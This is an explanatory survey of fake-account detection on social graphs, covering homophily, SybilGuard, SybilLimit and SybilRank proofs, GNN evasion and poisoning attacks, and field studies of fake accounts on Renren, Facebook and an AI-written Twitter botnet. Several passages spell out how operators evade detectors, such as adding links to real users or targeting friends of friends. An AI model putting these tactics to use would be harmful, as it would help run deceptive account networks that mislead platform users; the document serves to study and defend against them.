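# Learning on social networks when adversaries create accounts or change links

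## Learning from a social graph that someone is manipulating

A social graph is a network whose nodes are the accounts on a platform and whose links are friendships, follows or interactions between them. Platforms and researchers train models on such graphs to find fake accounts, bots (accounts that software operates) and false news. The people behind those accounts and stories can change the graph by opening new accounts, adding or dropping links and rewriting profiles, and they sometimes do so only to make the model err in their favour. Researchers who study the problem try to anticipate such changes when they build a model, and to work out which guarantees about the model still hold afterward.

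A fake account, which researchers often call a Sybil, is an account created to deceive, usually by someone who runs many of them. Douceur, who introduced the Sybil attack, showed that a system without a central authority to vouch for identities cannot in general stop one party from presenting several identities, as *Identity Amortization* (2026) recounts. Social platforms could act as that authority, but most let people sign up without proving who they are and look for fakes afterwards. Facebook removed 1.3 billion fake accounts in 2021, as Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan report in *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (2025).

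### Why a neighbour's label is evidence

Most of this work is based on node classification, which Bhagat, Cormode and Muthukrishnan (2011), in *Node Classification in Social Networks*, define as producing a good label for every node in a network where some nodes are already labeled. Here the labels are "real" and "fake", and a platform may know them for only a small part of its accounts. A classifier can use what an account displays, such as its age or posts, and simple facts about its position, such as how many links it has. It can also use the labels of neighboring accounts, which ordinary classification does not do because it treats each case as independent of the others.

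A neighbour's label is informative because people do not form links at random. Similar people have contact more often than dissimilar people, a tendency called homophily. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed decades of evidence for homophily in marriage, friendship, work and advice. In one national sample from the United States, only 8% of adults with two or more confidants named someone of another race, less than a seventh of the diversity that random choice would have produced.

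On a social graph with fake accounts, homophily means that linked accounts tend to share the label "real" or "fake". The usual measure is the homophily ratio, the share of all links that join two accounts with the same label. McPherson and colleagues separate the homophily that group sizes alone would produce from any beyond it, but the ratio combines the two. If 5% of accounts are fake and everybody links at random, 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%, of links still join accounts with the same label, even though a neighbour's label is no evidence of an account's own. A detector needs fake accounts to have clearly more fake neighbours than real accounts do.

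Fake accounts also cluster, but for a different reason than people do: real users turn them down. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan base their case for graph-based detection on this. An operator can write any name, biography or post, but a friend request becomes a link only if the other side accepts. So an attack link (a link between a fake account and a real one, or "attack edge" in the literature) takes effort, while an operator can link fakes to each other at will. The argument has become stronger as text generators have improved. *CSC* (2026), a paper on bot detection, starts from the premise that automated accounts can now write fluent, human-like posts, so text is weaker evidence, while links, account metadata and behaviour may still reveal a bot. The argument is weaker on platforms where anyone can follow anyone, because there only the follows that a fake account receives depend on another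 person's choice. It can also be false of a given network. On Renren, a Chinese platform, researchers found fake accounts embedded in real communities.

### Three families of learner

Spreading trust by random walks requires no training. Each walk starts at one of a few accounts that someone has verified as real, moves to a random neighbour at each step, and stops after a few steps. Accounts where many walks end get a high trust score. Detectors such as SybilRank compute these scores in rounds, without simulating walks. In each round, the detector splits every account's score equally among its neighbours, then adds up the shares each account receives to get its new score.

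*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) gives the assumptions behind SybilRank and its predecessor SybilGuard: the real accounts are well connected among themselves, and few attack links join them to the fakes. Suppose there are 5,000 links among the real accounts and 10 attack links. The real accounts then hold 10,000 ends of links to each other and 10 ends of attack links, so a typical random walker among them has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing to the fakes at each step. A ten-step walk stays among real accounts about 99 times in 100. The walks have to be short because after very many steps the starting point no longer matters, and an account's score depends only on how many links it has.

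Collective classification labels linked accounts jointly, so that each label influences the labels around it. In the simplest version that Bhagat and colleagues describe, an ordinary classifier takes the neighbours' labels as inputs and predicts labels for unlabelled accounts. It then keeps rerunning with its latest predictions as inputs until the labels stop changing or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

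Belief propagation does something similar with probabilities. Each account starts with a prior probability of being fake, each link has a weight that favours giving both accounts the same label, and the algorithm passes messages along the links to update the probabilities. For example, if the weight is 0.9 for equal labels and 0.1 for different ones, one neighbour known to be fake raises an account's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Adding a neighbour known to be real brings it back to 0.5, because the factors from the two links cancel when multiplied. One attack link can therefore cancel the evidence from one link to another fake.

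*Interpreting Graph-based Sybil Detection Methods as Low-Pass Filtering* (2022) notes that the random-walk methods it reviews can use known real accounts or known fakes but not both, and that belief propagation scales badly and may never converge. However, *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation* (2018) showed that both approaches work by repeatedly applying a local rule to every account. Its detector, SybilSCAR, uses a new rule of the same kind.

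A graph neural network (GNN) also combines each account with its neighbours in rounds, but it learns from examples how to combine them. Each account starts as a list of numbers, such as its age, its follower count and an encoding of its posts. In a basic design, one layer of the network averages that list with the neighbours' lists, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. After two layers, an account's numbers depend on everything within two links of it, and a final step turns them into a probability that the account is fake. Averaging helps when neighbours share a label, but Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan explain that links between fake and real accounts mix the features of the two classes and blur the boundary between them, so the detector passes more fakes as real (false negatives).

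### What an attacker can change, and when

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph*, distinguish attacks that change links, attacks that change features such as profile data, and attacks that add nodes. Adding a link is usually the easiest change. Removing one may require access that the attacker lacks. Rewiring, which drops one link and adds another, keeps an account's number of links constant and so attracts less notice. On a social platform, an operator can drop the links of its own accounts but cannot normally end a friendship between two strangers, so an experiment that lets the attacker delete any link overstates what the attacker can do. Node injection, which adds new accounts and links but leaves existing accounts unchanged, seems closer to what operators of fake accounts can do.

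Training labels are also vulnerable to manipulation. Some datasets label accounts as fake if they disappeared after a certain period and as real if they remained, a shortcut that Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan criticise. A fake account that lasts long enough is therefore labelled real in the training data.

Evasion means manipulating the input to a trained model, and poisoning means manipulating its training data. Researchers disagree about which does more damage. Chen and colleagues wrote that poisoning mostly works poorly because retraining softens its effect, whereas *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) treats it as the more damaging of the two. The best evidence is *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* by Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), which reports more than 453,000 experiments. With one changed link per target, an attack called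 Nettack made undefended GNNs misclassify an average of 27.8% of targets by evasion and 32.5% by poisoning. Those averages come from three standard test graphs, all of them citation networks rather than social platforms. On a live platform the distinction is less clear, because the platform retrains its model on a graph that already contains the fake accounts and links.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know the whole model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, they have neither the parameters nor the labels, and can at most try a limited number of inputs and see the results. Gray-box attacks fall between these, and papers define them differently. In the version Ngo and colleagues use, the attacker has the training data and labels and uses them to train a substitute model for planning the attack. Few real attackers have white-box access, but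 assuming it is useful for proofs because a guarantee that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one with the same powers.

The budget is the limit that a model places on the attacker. Papers count quite different things:

- Chen and colleagues cap the number of links that the attacker adds or removes.
- *Navigating the Black Box* (2025), on node injection, caps the number of new nodes and the number of links that each may have.
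- Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs*, cap the number of real accounts that the fakes reach. The attacker may create as many fakes as there are real accounts, and may add any number of links to the real accounts within reach.
- Yu, Vorobeychik and Alfeld (2018), in *Adversarial Classification on Social Networks*, study malicious messages, and cap how far the attacker may alter a message from its original form.

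It matters a good deal whether the attacker's budget limits the number of attack links or the number of real accounts they reach. If 1,000 fake accounts all befriend the same 50 careless users, the attacker has made 50,000 attack links but has reached only 50 real accounts. An attack with at most 50 links can reach at most 50 real accounts, so a defence that withstands every attack reaching at most 50 accounts also withstands every attack with at most 50 links. The converse is false. Bressan and colleagues call their budget, which limits the accounts reached, the more realistic one. That seems right if the hard part is finding people who accept strangers, but less clearly so if each new request may be refused, even by someone who has accepted others.

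### A worked example

A toy detector makes the value of attack links concrete. It gives each account a suspicion score between 0 and 1, replaces that score by the average over the account and its neighbours, and flags anything from 0.5 upwards. This is roughly one GNN layer with the learning stripped out. A fake account scores 0.9, and so do its two neighbours, both fake, so the average is 0.9 and the detector flags it. The operator then gets four real users, who score 0.1 each, to accept a friend request. The average now runs over seven accounts:

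(3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 7 = 3.1 / 7 ≈ 0.44

The detector now classifies the account as real, although its profile hasn't changed. This is evasion with a budget of four added links, since three would have left the average at exactly 0.5. If the operator can also remove the links to the two other fakes, two real friends are enough, since (0.9 + 0.2) / 3 ≈ 0.37. The scores 0.9 and 0.1 are equally far from the threshold of 0.5, so the real accounts in the average have to outnumber the fake ones. An account with twenty fake neighbours therefore needs twenty-two real ones, because the average also includes its own score.

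This attack raises a detector's false negative rate, the share of fake accounts it classifies as real, but may not change its AUC. The AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A real user with nine real friends who accepts the fake's request ends up with a score of (10 × 0.1 + 0.9) / 11 ≈ 0.17, still far below the fake's 0.44. The ranking is unchanged, but the threshold is now too high to catch the fake. A high AUC after an attack therefore does not show that the detector still catches any fakes at the threshold in use.

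The number of links an account already has also affects how easily attackers can make a trained GNN misclassify it. Ngo and colleagues found that attacks on undefended models succeeded against the best-connected nodes only 5% to 28% of the time, and that nodes with few links were much more vulnerable. They argue that earlier tests overstated how fragile GNNs are because they tended to under-represent well-connected nodes. This is reassuring for popular real accounts that someone wants to make look fake, but less so for detecting fake accounts, because their operators have considerable control over how many links they have and to whom.

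### Three aims

Much detection research aims to find most of the fake accounts. Bressan and colleagues let the learner make label queries, which are costly checks, such as a human review, that reveal whether one account is fake. The learner must then produce a list of suspects that is wrong about at most a chosen fraction of all accounts. If the graph has a million accounts and the fraction is 1%, the list may be wrong about 10,000 accounts, and the requirement doesn't restrict which ones.

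*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim at the prediction for a specific node, from non-targeted attacks, which lower performance over the whole test set. Somebody who runs a newspaper's account, for example, cares about the prediction for that account and hardly at all about the average. The corresponding guarantee for a single account is a certificate, a proof that no manipulation within a stated budget can change the account's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

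The remaining aim is to limit the harm that spreads. Yu and colleagues score a platform by the expected number of users whom benign content reaches minus the expected number whom malicious content reaches, with a weight that sets how much each matters. Every account has its own filter, so a false story that gets past one may stop at the next. The attacker picks both the starting account and the form of the message. The false negative rate counts every missed fake account equally, but a thousand dormant fakes don't affect this score, while one that starts a widely shared false story can lower it a lot.

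## What fake accounts have been observed to do

SybilGuard and similar early detectors depend on fake accounts having few links to real ones. Their designers tested them by adding clusters of simulated fake accounts to real social graphs, which built this assumption into the tests. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson et al., 2011) was the first large study to check the assumption against fake accounts that real operators had created.

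### Fake accounts on Renren

Renren was then China's largest social network, with 120 million users and two-way friendships like Facebook's. Many of its fake accounts advertised for companies. They had full profiles with photographs of attractive young people. In a checked sample, 77.3% presented themselves as women, compared with 46.5% of all users.

The social network Renren gave the researchers 1,000 accounts it had already identified as fake and 1,000 real ones, and volunteers checked both sets by reading profiles, messages and shared links. The fake accounts sent far more friend requests than the real ones, and their friends rarely knew one another. Between August 2010 and February 2011, Renren used a detector based on such differences to ban about 100,000 accounts. It also supplied about 560,000 accounts it had banned since 2008 using earlier methods. The study of links covers all 667,723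 of these banned accounts.

Real users accepted 26% of the requests sent by the checked fakes, compared with 79% of those sent by real users. But an operator can send many requests, and the refusals did not keep the number of attack links small. The largest connected group of fakes had 63,541 members, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 attack links. Each fake in the group had on average about 155 real friends and 4 fake ones. A random walk at one of these fakes would move to a real account about 97% of the time.

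Only 20% of the fakes had a link to another fake (the paper's introduction gives a looser figure of under 30%). Those that did formed 7,094 separate groups, nearly all with fewer than ten members. Every group had more attack links than internal links.

Some homophily remained, since about 2.7% of the friends of a fake in the largest group were also fake, while the banned fakes made up only about 0.6% of all accounts. A trained model might be able to use that difference, but a detector that averages over neighbours, like the toy detector above, would not, because nearly all the neighbours are real.

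The links between fakes seem to have been accidental. Yang and colleagues took 1,000 fakes from the largest group and put each one's links in order of creation. In all but a handful of accounts, the links to other fakes came at almost random points in the account's life. An operator who wanted to make fakes look established would have linked them to each other first and approached real users afterwards.

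The researchers' explanation comes from three commercial programs for running fake accounts on Renren. According to their advertising, the programs crawl from friend to friend looking for popular users, who are more willing to accept strangers. A successful fake becomes popular too, so another fake's software sometimes finds it and sends it a request. Fakes accept nearly all requests, and 80% of those checked had accepted every request they received. This explanation fits the timing data well but is less secure than those data, because it relies on the programs' advertising and not on logs of how operators used them.

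### A field experiment on Facebook

An operator who plans the order of requests can get much more than 26% of them accepted. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks and recorded who accepted their requests (*The Socialbot Network*, 2011).

The accounts first befriended each other, because people respond better to a profile that already has a normal number of friends. They then sent requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, with each account sending 25 per day to avoid triggering Facebook's checks for automation. Of these users, 976 (19.3%) accepted. Users accepted requests from profiles posing as women more often than from those posing as men (22.3% against 15.9%), and users with more friends were more likely to accept. The plan then called for the fake accounts to drop their links to one another, so that no tight cluster would remain.

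In the last six weeks of the study, the fake accounts sent 3,517 friend requests to friends of their new friends, and 1,921 people (54.6%) accepted. The acceptance rate rose with the number of mutual friends, to as much as 80%. Another 331 users in this wider circle sent friend requests to the fake accounts.

The result for strangers is close to the Renren figure. It also matches an earlier experiment by Bilge and colleagues, which Boshmaf and colleagues cite. In that experiment, about 20% of users accepted a request from an invented stranger, but more than 60% accepted one from a profile that imitated somebody already on their friend list. All these rates are at least fifteen years old, and people may have become more careful since. The advantage of having mutual friends seems more likely to last than any particular percentage, because mutual friends also affect how real friendships form.

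Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts, and only after users had flagged them as spam. In an earlier pilot study, the researchers ran 15 accounts that neither befriended each other nor posted updates, and 93% of those were gone by the end. The researchers attribute the difference to the friendships and posts they added in the later study. But 15 accounts is a small sample, and because they made both changes at once, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

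### Accounts that write with language models

On Twitter, now X, users can follow others without their approval, so an operator can build up links without persuading anyone. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a group of accounts that did this. Yang and Menczer searched for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT used when refusing requests and that careless operators sometimes posted unread. The search returned 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, about three quarters were probably people quoting ChatGPT, but some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious news sites. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and named the group "fox8" after one of the sites.

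These accounts followed each other heavily. On average, each had 74 followers, of which about 14, or nearly a fifth, were other bots. Renren's fakes had a far smaller share of fakes among their friends. Each bot followed 140 accounts on average, about 13 of them bots. These counts varied little from bot to bot, whereas real accounts' follower counts vary enormously, and Yang and Menczer conclude that somebody engineered the links. The bots also replied to each other. About 0.2% of all possible pairs had exchanged a reply, compared with 0.016% in a group of other accounts that had posted the same ChatGPT phrase.

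Yang and Menczer's findings conflict with those from Renren less than they appear to. Yang and Menczer studied a single botnet, while Renren's bans covered three years of fake accounts from many sources. A follow from another bot also takes no effort to get and raises a public follower count, whereas the fake accounts on Renren were meant to show advertisements to friends who were real people.

Only someone who looked at the accounts together could see the cluster. Botometer, a public tool that scores one account at a time on more than 1,000 features, including some about the account's network, rated almost all of the bots as human. Most of the bots were also more than seven years old, so a platform that trusted older accounts would have trusted them.

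The accounts' writing did not help much in detecting them either. Yang and Menczer ran the classifier that OpenAI then offered for detecting AI text on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, using the threshold that best separated the botnet from known humans. It flagged 815 accounts. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short messages, such as "thank you".

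Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, tries to avoid the weakness of judging messages one at a time. The method scores each message with a text detector, then looks for concentrations of high scores by user, time window and topic. Grimme planted GPT-written campaigns in real message streams, and the method recovered them. Applied to posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it showed increases in AI-written content and coordinated activity. The planted campaigns are firmer evidence because Grimme knew which messages were artificial. The election trend depends on the detector being right about messages whose authors nobody has identified, and the 815 flagged accounts show how that can go wrong. Coordination in this study means posting similar messages at the same time, which need not involve any link between the accounts.

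Platforms' own disclosures in 2026 cover more accounts but give less detail. In August X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American data centres and their effect on electricity bills. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, the company gave no details about the operators, how many people the accounts reached, or what the rest of the accounts were doing. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that a Clemson University researcher looked at the accounts blamed for stirring up opposition to data centres and found that most had no engagement.

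A month earlier X had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply automatically to other people's posts. X's head of product said most were meant to grow a following and attract offers of paid promotion (Fernandez 2026, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live*). Replying to strangers is thus a way of asking for links on a platform without friend requests. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mention a Pakistani network that used AI to identify targets as well as to write posts and generate video. If that means choosing whom to approach, AI was used for the decision that mattered most in the Facebook experiment. Neither company has published acceptance rates or a graph for these accounts, and the 2023 botnet still seems to provide the most detailed public record of how accounts with AI-written posts link to one another.

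### Researchers see the accounts that failed

Except for the Facebook experiment, all of this evidence comes from accounts that someone detected or that revealed themselves as fake. These accounts may behave differently from those that remain undetected.

Yang and colleagues report that 80% of the fake accounts Renren banned had no links to other fakes, but the share among all fakes may be lower, because linked fakes may have been harder to catch. For example, if half of all fakes were linked to other fakes, and Renren caught 20% of those and 80% of the rest, then 80% of the banned accounts would be isolated. One signal in the new detector was that an account's friends do not know each other, and a fake inside a tight cluster of fakes would not show it. That detector supplied only about 100,000 of the accounts. For the other 560,000, the paper does not describe Renren's methods in enough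 detail to tell whether they favored isolated or linked fakes. The 80% figure may also be too high because a friend who was an uncaught fake counts as a real user, so some of the "attack links" must have joined two fakes.

The main finding holds despite both problems. Even if a tenth of the largest group's apparently real friends had been uncaught fakes, nearly nine million attack links would remain. A biased sample can still prove that operators do something on a large scale, but it is poor evidence of how common the behaviour is among all fakes. A learner that estimates proportions from banned accounts will be tuned to the operators who were easiest to catch.

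The botnet on Twitter came to light because its operator did not filter out ChatGPT's refusals. Yang and Menczer call it "likely the tip of the iceberg" because other operators may be more careful. They also point out that the 1,205 posts that gave the bots away are a skewed sample. About 81% of them came from requests for harmful content, but those are the requests ChatGPT refuses, so the figure shows little about what the operator usually asked for.

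Counts of removals are also hard to interpret because a large total mostly measures how easily operators can try again. X told British members of parliament that it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam, according to Lisboeta.news' *Social network X suspends 800 million accounts in 2024 related to manipulation* (2026). The article puts the platform's monthly active users at 300 million, so most of the suspended accounts must have been short-lived or idle. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, makes the related point that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", and recalls foreign campaigns with alarming numbers of accounts that hardly anybody had read.

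One remedy is to start from accounts already known to be fake. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, buys fake engagement and tracks which accounts the platforms remove. In one round, X and VKontakte removed a larger share of the accounts involved than other platforms did, while Instagram and TikTok removed only a small share. A study of banned Instagram accounts would therefore have missed most of the fakes in that test.

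Outside investigators can also compare their own list of accounts with a platform's bans. Science Feedback's *Twitter/X fails to act on Doppelganger-related notices* concerns a network connected to Doppelganger, a Russian influence operation. X had suspended about half of the network's accounts by the time a report on the network appeared in September 2024. Of the 663 posts still online then, 656 were accessible three weeks later.

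Asking people to label a random sample of accounts would avoid the filter, but only if they can tell fake accounts from real ones. SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 1,122 participants picked out the AI-written political post in 58.6% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Participants tended to take negative posts for human ones, so reviewers might miss hostile AI-written messages more often than friendly ones. Volunteers on Renren had much more information, including private messages and email addresses.

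### What an attacker model has to allow for

Mathematical models usually assume that each link takes an attacker a fixed amount of effort. For real operators, the effort depends on how many requests they send, and they need fewer per link as they go. At the acceptance rates on Facebook, a link to a random stranger took about five requests and a link to a friend of a friend fewer than two. At 25 requests a day, one account could gain about five friends daily from strangers, and later almost fourteen from friends of friends. Some links took no requests because real users sometimes sent one to the fake account first. Limits on how fast accounts can send requests constrain operators, but only loosely. On Renren, a limit of 40 requests an hour would have caught about 70% of the checked fakes and no real users, yet Boshmaf and colleagues' accounts stayed far below that rate and still gained friends.

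Counting attack links can give a very different measure of an attack than counting the real accounts they reach. Renren's second-largest group had only 631 fakes but 1,040,745 attack links, and these reached just 21,014 users, or about 50 links per user. The largest group had about 1.5 links for each user it reached. The second-largest group would count as a huge attack under a budget on links, but a modest one under the budget on reached accounts that Bressan and colleagues prefer. The largest group is large under either budget. It reached 6.5 million people, about 5% of Renren's users, which is a problem for proofs that assume few attack links.

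Operators cannot freely choose whom they reach. The people who accept their friend requests disproportionately have many friends or a friend in common with the fake account, and even under the best conditions in the Facebook experiment, about one in five refused. A model that lets the attacker link to any real account therefore gives the attacker too much power. This is harmless in a proof but makes an experiment exaggerate the damage. None of the studies with link data records an operator removing a friendship between two real users.

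The operator of fake accounts controls the links among them. Most of the fakes on Renren had no links to each other, while those in the Twitter botnet had many. The Facebook accounts linked to each other at the start, with a plan to delete those links later. A defence that assumes fakes are clustered, or that they are isolated, therefore relies on something the operator can change within hours.

Accounts in one campaign have to push the same message, which may be harder to change. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, a comparison of campaigns that pose as grassroots movements, found similar traces of coordination in every country it covered. According to the paper, this is because a campaign needs its accounts to repeat its message, and because the people hired to run them have little motivation to give each one a distinct personality. Language models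 weaken the second reason, because a model can write many different personalities with little human effort. The first still holds, but a model can also phrase one message in many ways, so a detector that looks for repeated wording would have to recognise repeated meaning.

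## Proofs that rest on fake accounts having few links to real ones

Several detectors come with a proof that only a limited number of fake accounts can pass as real. The limit grows with the number of attack links between fake and real accounts, so the guarantee is useful only where these links are scarce. On Renren, Yang and colleagues counted nearly ten million attack links around a single group of fakes. The proofs still matter because they identify the conditions that must hold for links alone to expose a fake, and later methods try to address the conditions that fail.

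### Why short walks rarely reach the fakes

A cut is the set of links that join one part of a network to the rest. The attack links are the cut between the real accounts and the fakes. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) bounds how often a random walk crosses this cut. If g attack links join n real accounts to the fakes, a walk of l steps that starts at a random real account crosses an attack link with probability at most gl/n. The bound holds because the chance of crossing at least once is at most the sum of the chances of crossing at each step. With a million real accounts, 1,000 attack links and 20 steps, the bound is 2%.

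The walk must stay among the real accounts and also be able to reach all of them. The mixing time of a network is the number of steps after which a walker's position hardly depends on its starting point. A network is fast mixing if this number is of order log n for n accounts, so that doubling the number of accounts adds only a fixed number of steps. The proofs therefore assume that attack links are few, so that short walks stay among the real accounts, and that the network of real accounts is fast mixing, so that short walks can reach every real account.

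### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit are meant for peer-to-peer systems without a central operator, where each user (the verifier) must decide whether to accept another (the suspect). Both use random routes, a variant of random walks. For each link a route might arrive by, an account chooses at random, in advance, the link it will leave by. Two routes that cross the same link in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on.

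In SybilGuard, the verifier accepts a suspect if their routes meet. Two real users' routes must be about √n log n steps long to meet reliably. An operator can start routes from any number of fakes, but routes that enter through the same attack link merge there and differ only in how many steps they have left. SybilGuard lets only one identity register per route, so each attack link admits at most about √n log n fakes. In a synthetic network of a million users, that was nearly 2,000 fakes per attack link. Above roughly 15,000 attack links there was no bound, because the verifier's own long route was then too likely to cross to the fakes.

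Yu, Gibbons and colleagues (2008), in *SybilLimit*, replaced the single long route by many short ones. Each account starts r routes of w steps, where w is about log n and r is proportional to the square root of m, the number of links between real accounts. It registers its identity at the last link of each route. The verifier accepts a suspect who has registered at a link where one of the verifier's own routes ended. A rough count then gives the bound:

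- In one run, an attack link gives the fakes at most w places to register among the real accounts, one for each number of steps that a route may have left.
- With g attack links and r runs, the fakes get at most g·w·r registrations.
- The verifier's r routes end at random links. There are 2m possibilities, since direction counts, so a given registration matches one of them with probability of about r/2m.
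- The expected number of matches is g·w·r²/2m. Since r² is proportional to m, the m cancels and a constant times g·w is left, which is of order g log n.

Some of the verifier's routes will still cross to the fakes, where the operator controls their path. SybilLimit therefore also limits how many suspects the verifier may accept through any one final link. In the same synthetic network, it admitted about 10 fakes per attack link for up to about 100,000 attack links.

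Yu, Gibbons and colleagues also proved that no method based on mixing time can do much better, because an attacker can always get at least a constant number of fakes accepted per attack link. If every fake has a few attack links, such a method can't guarantee that any of them will be rejected.

### SybilRank, step by step

A social platform can see its whole graph and has no need of routes or registrations. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed SybilRank for this case. It has four steps:

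1. Staff check a small number of accounts and choose K real ones as trusted seeds. Each seed gets 1/K of a fixed total of trust, and all other accounts get none.
2. Trust spreads along the links for about log n rounds. In each round i, account v's new trust is Tᵢ(v) = Σ Tᵢ₋₁(u)/deg(u), where the sum runs over the neighbours u of account v and deg(u) is the number of links u has.
3. SybilRank divides each account's final trust by its number of links.
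4. It sorts the accounts by the result. Reviewers start at the bottom of the list, and check random samples further up to see how quickly the share of fakes falls.

The spreading has to stop before trust across the whole network depends only on each account's number of links. When it stops, trust among the real accounts is already nearly proportional to their number of links, so a real user with 200 friends has about a hundred times as much trust as one with two. Dividing each account's trust by its number of links gives these two users about the same score. Without the division, newcomers with few links would look like fakes, and fakes with many links would look real.

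Cao and colleagues illustrate this with nine accounts. The five real accounts have six links among them, the four fake accounts have five, and one attack link connects the two groups. Two of the real accounts start with 324 units of trust each. After four rounds, the fakes hold 98 of the 648 units. The real accounts have between 30 and 48 units per link, with the lowest value at the account that accepted the attack link, and the fakes have between 5 and 18. If the rounds continue long enough, every account ends up with 27 units per link, and the ranking no longer separates real accounts from fake ones.

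### What the bound allows

The theorem for SybilRank is that if g attack links land at random on a fast-mixing network, the number of fakes that rank above real accounts is of order g log n. In an informal version of the argument, the total trust is 1 and the graph has m links, so trust can move in 2m directions. All of it moves in every round, so a randomly placed attack link carries an average of 1/(2m) to the fakes per round. Over log n rounds, g attack links carry about g log n/(2m). A typical real account ends up with at least 1/(2m) per link. A fake has at least one link and needs the same trust per link to rank as high, so the trust that reaches the fakes is enough for at most about g log n of them.

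Ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, a bound of log n undetected fakes per attack link allows about 20 per link in a network of a million accounts. With 1,000 attack links, up to 20,000 fakes may go undetected, or 2% of all accounts, which a platform might well accept. At 50,000 attack links, one for every twenty accounts, the bound equals the number of accounts and so rules out nothing. With the 10 fakes per link that SybilLimit admitted in its experiment, this would happen at 100,000 attack links. Renren had 120 million users, so log n is about 27. Its largest group of fakes had 63,541 accounts, but the bound would allow more than 260 million undetected fakes for that group's attack links.

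A ranking can be informative even when its guarantee rules nothing out. Cao and colleagues connected 5,000 simulated fakes to a sample of 10,000 Facebook accounts with 1,500 random attack links. The bound was about 20,000 fakes, four times as many as existed, yet SybilRank had an AUC of about 0.7. Tuenti, a Spanish social network, also found SybilRank useful in a trial on its own accounts.

Operators can't improve their fakes' scores by linking them to each other. Extra links among fakes spread the same leaked trust more thinly, and in simulations SybilRank became more accurate as fakes added them. The same links made EigenTrust less accurate. In that older method, the walks keep jumping back to the seeds and scores aren't corrected for an account's number of links. An operator facing SybilRank therefore does best with no links among the fakes, and 80% of the fakes that Renren banned had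 none.

### Real accounts form communities

The early evidence for fast mixing came from the SybilLimit paper. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues tested samples of Friendster, LiveJournal and a co-author network of computer scientists, the largest with nearly a million accounts, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. However, detectors like SybilLimit first remove every account with fewer than five links, and repeat this until no such accounts remain. *SoK* (Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, 2013) applied the same step to four networks. It removed 36% of the accounts in a Facebook sample, 73% in a co-author network and 86% in a network of Wikipedia editors. These accounts were supposed to be real, but the detector in effect treats them as fake. Removing them makes the fast-mixing assumption hold better, mostly because it excludes the people for whom the assumption is false.

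Real people also form communities with few links between them, which is a problem for these proofs. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared four detectors that start from a single trusted account, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit. In a network made of two communities of 256 accounts, all four ranked the trusted account's community first, but their rankings otherwise had little in common. The detectors were finding the community around the trusted account, which contains every real account only if the real accounts form one community.

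Viswanath and colleagues then varied only the community structure. They started with 512 real accounts that had no communities and rewired a few links at a time, without changing how many links any account had, until only five links joined one half to the other. To each version they attached 256 fakes through 40 random attack links. As the halves separated, the AUC of all four detectors fell to nearly 0.5, the value for guessing. In the last version, the fakes had about 20 links to the trusted account's half, while the other real half had only five. This probably explains the result, because a detector that ranks the trusted half first, the fakes second and the other half last puts exactly half of the real accounts above the fakes, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

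The pattern also held across eight real networks, where stronger community structure went with a lower AUC (correlation −0.81). The fake accounts were simulated, and the networks were fairly small, with between 514 and about 15,000 accounts. But larger networks don't seem likely to have fewer communities.

Cao and colleagues partly address this in SybilRank by first running an ordinary community-detection algorithm, then having staff check a few accounts in each community and placing seeds in all of them. In a simulated network where four communities were joined only to a central one, by just 500 links, spreading 50 seeds over all five made the ranking more accurate than putting them all in the centre. They also note that SybilRank does not need any particular mixing time, as long as the real accounts mix faster than the network as a whole. If the real accounts mix slowly, even less trust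 reaches the fakes in log n rounds, but real users far from a seed may get too little.

Alvisi and colleagues call these results encouraging but note that they provide no strong guarantee. If a few seeds happen to lie next to attack links, walks from those seeds can concentrate their trust on a small set of fakes and lift them to the top of the combined ranking.

A less ambitious proposal is to give each user a list of accounts that are safe to trust, taken from that user's own community, instead of classifying every account. It ranks accounts with personalized PageRank, a random walk that returns to the user's account with a fixed probability at every step, and divides each account's score by its number of links. The proposal comes with a proof that if a community of s accounts has a mixing time of τ and far fewer than s/τ links to the outside, then for almost any starting account in it,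 members fill almost all of the top s places in the ranking.

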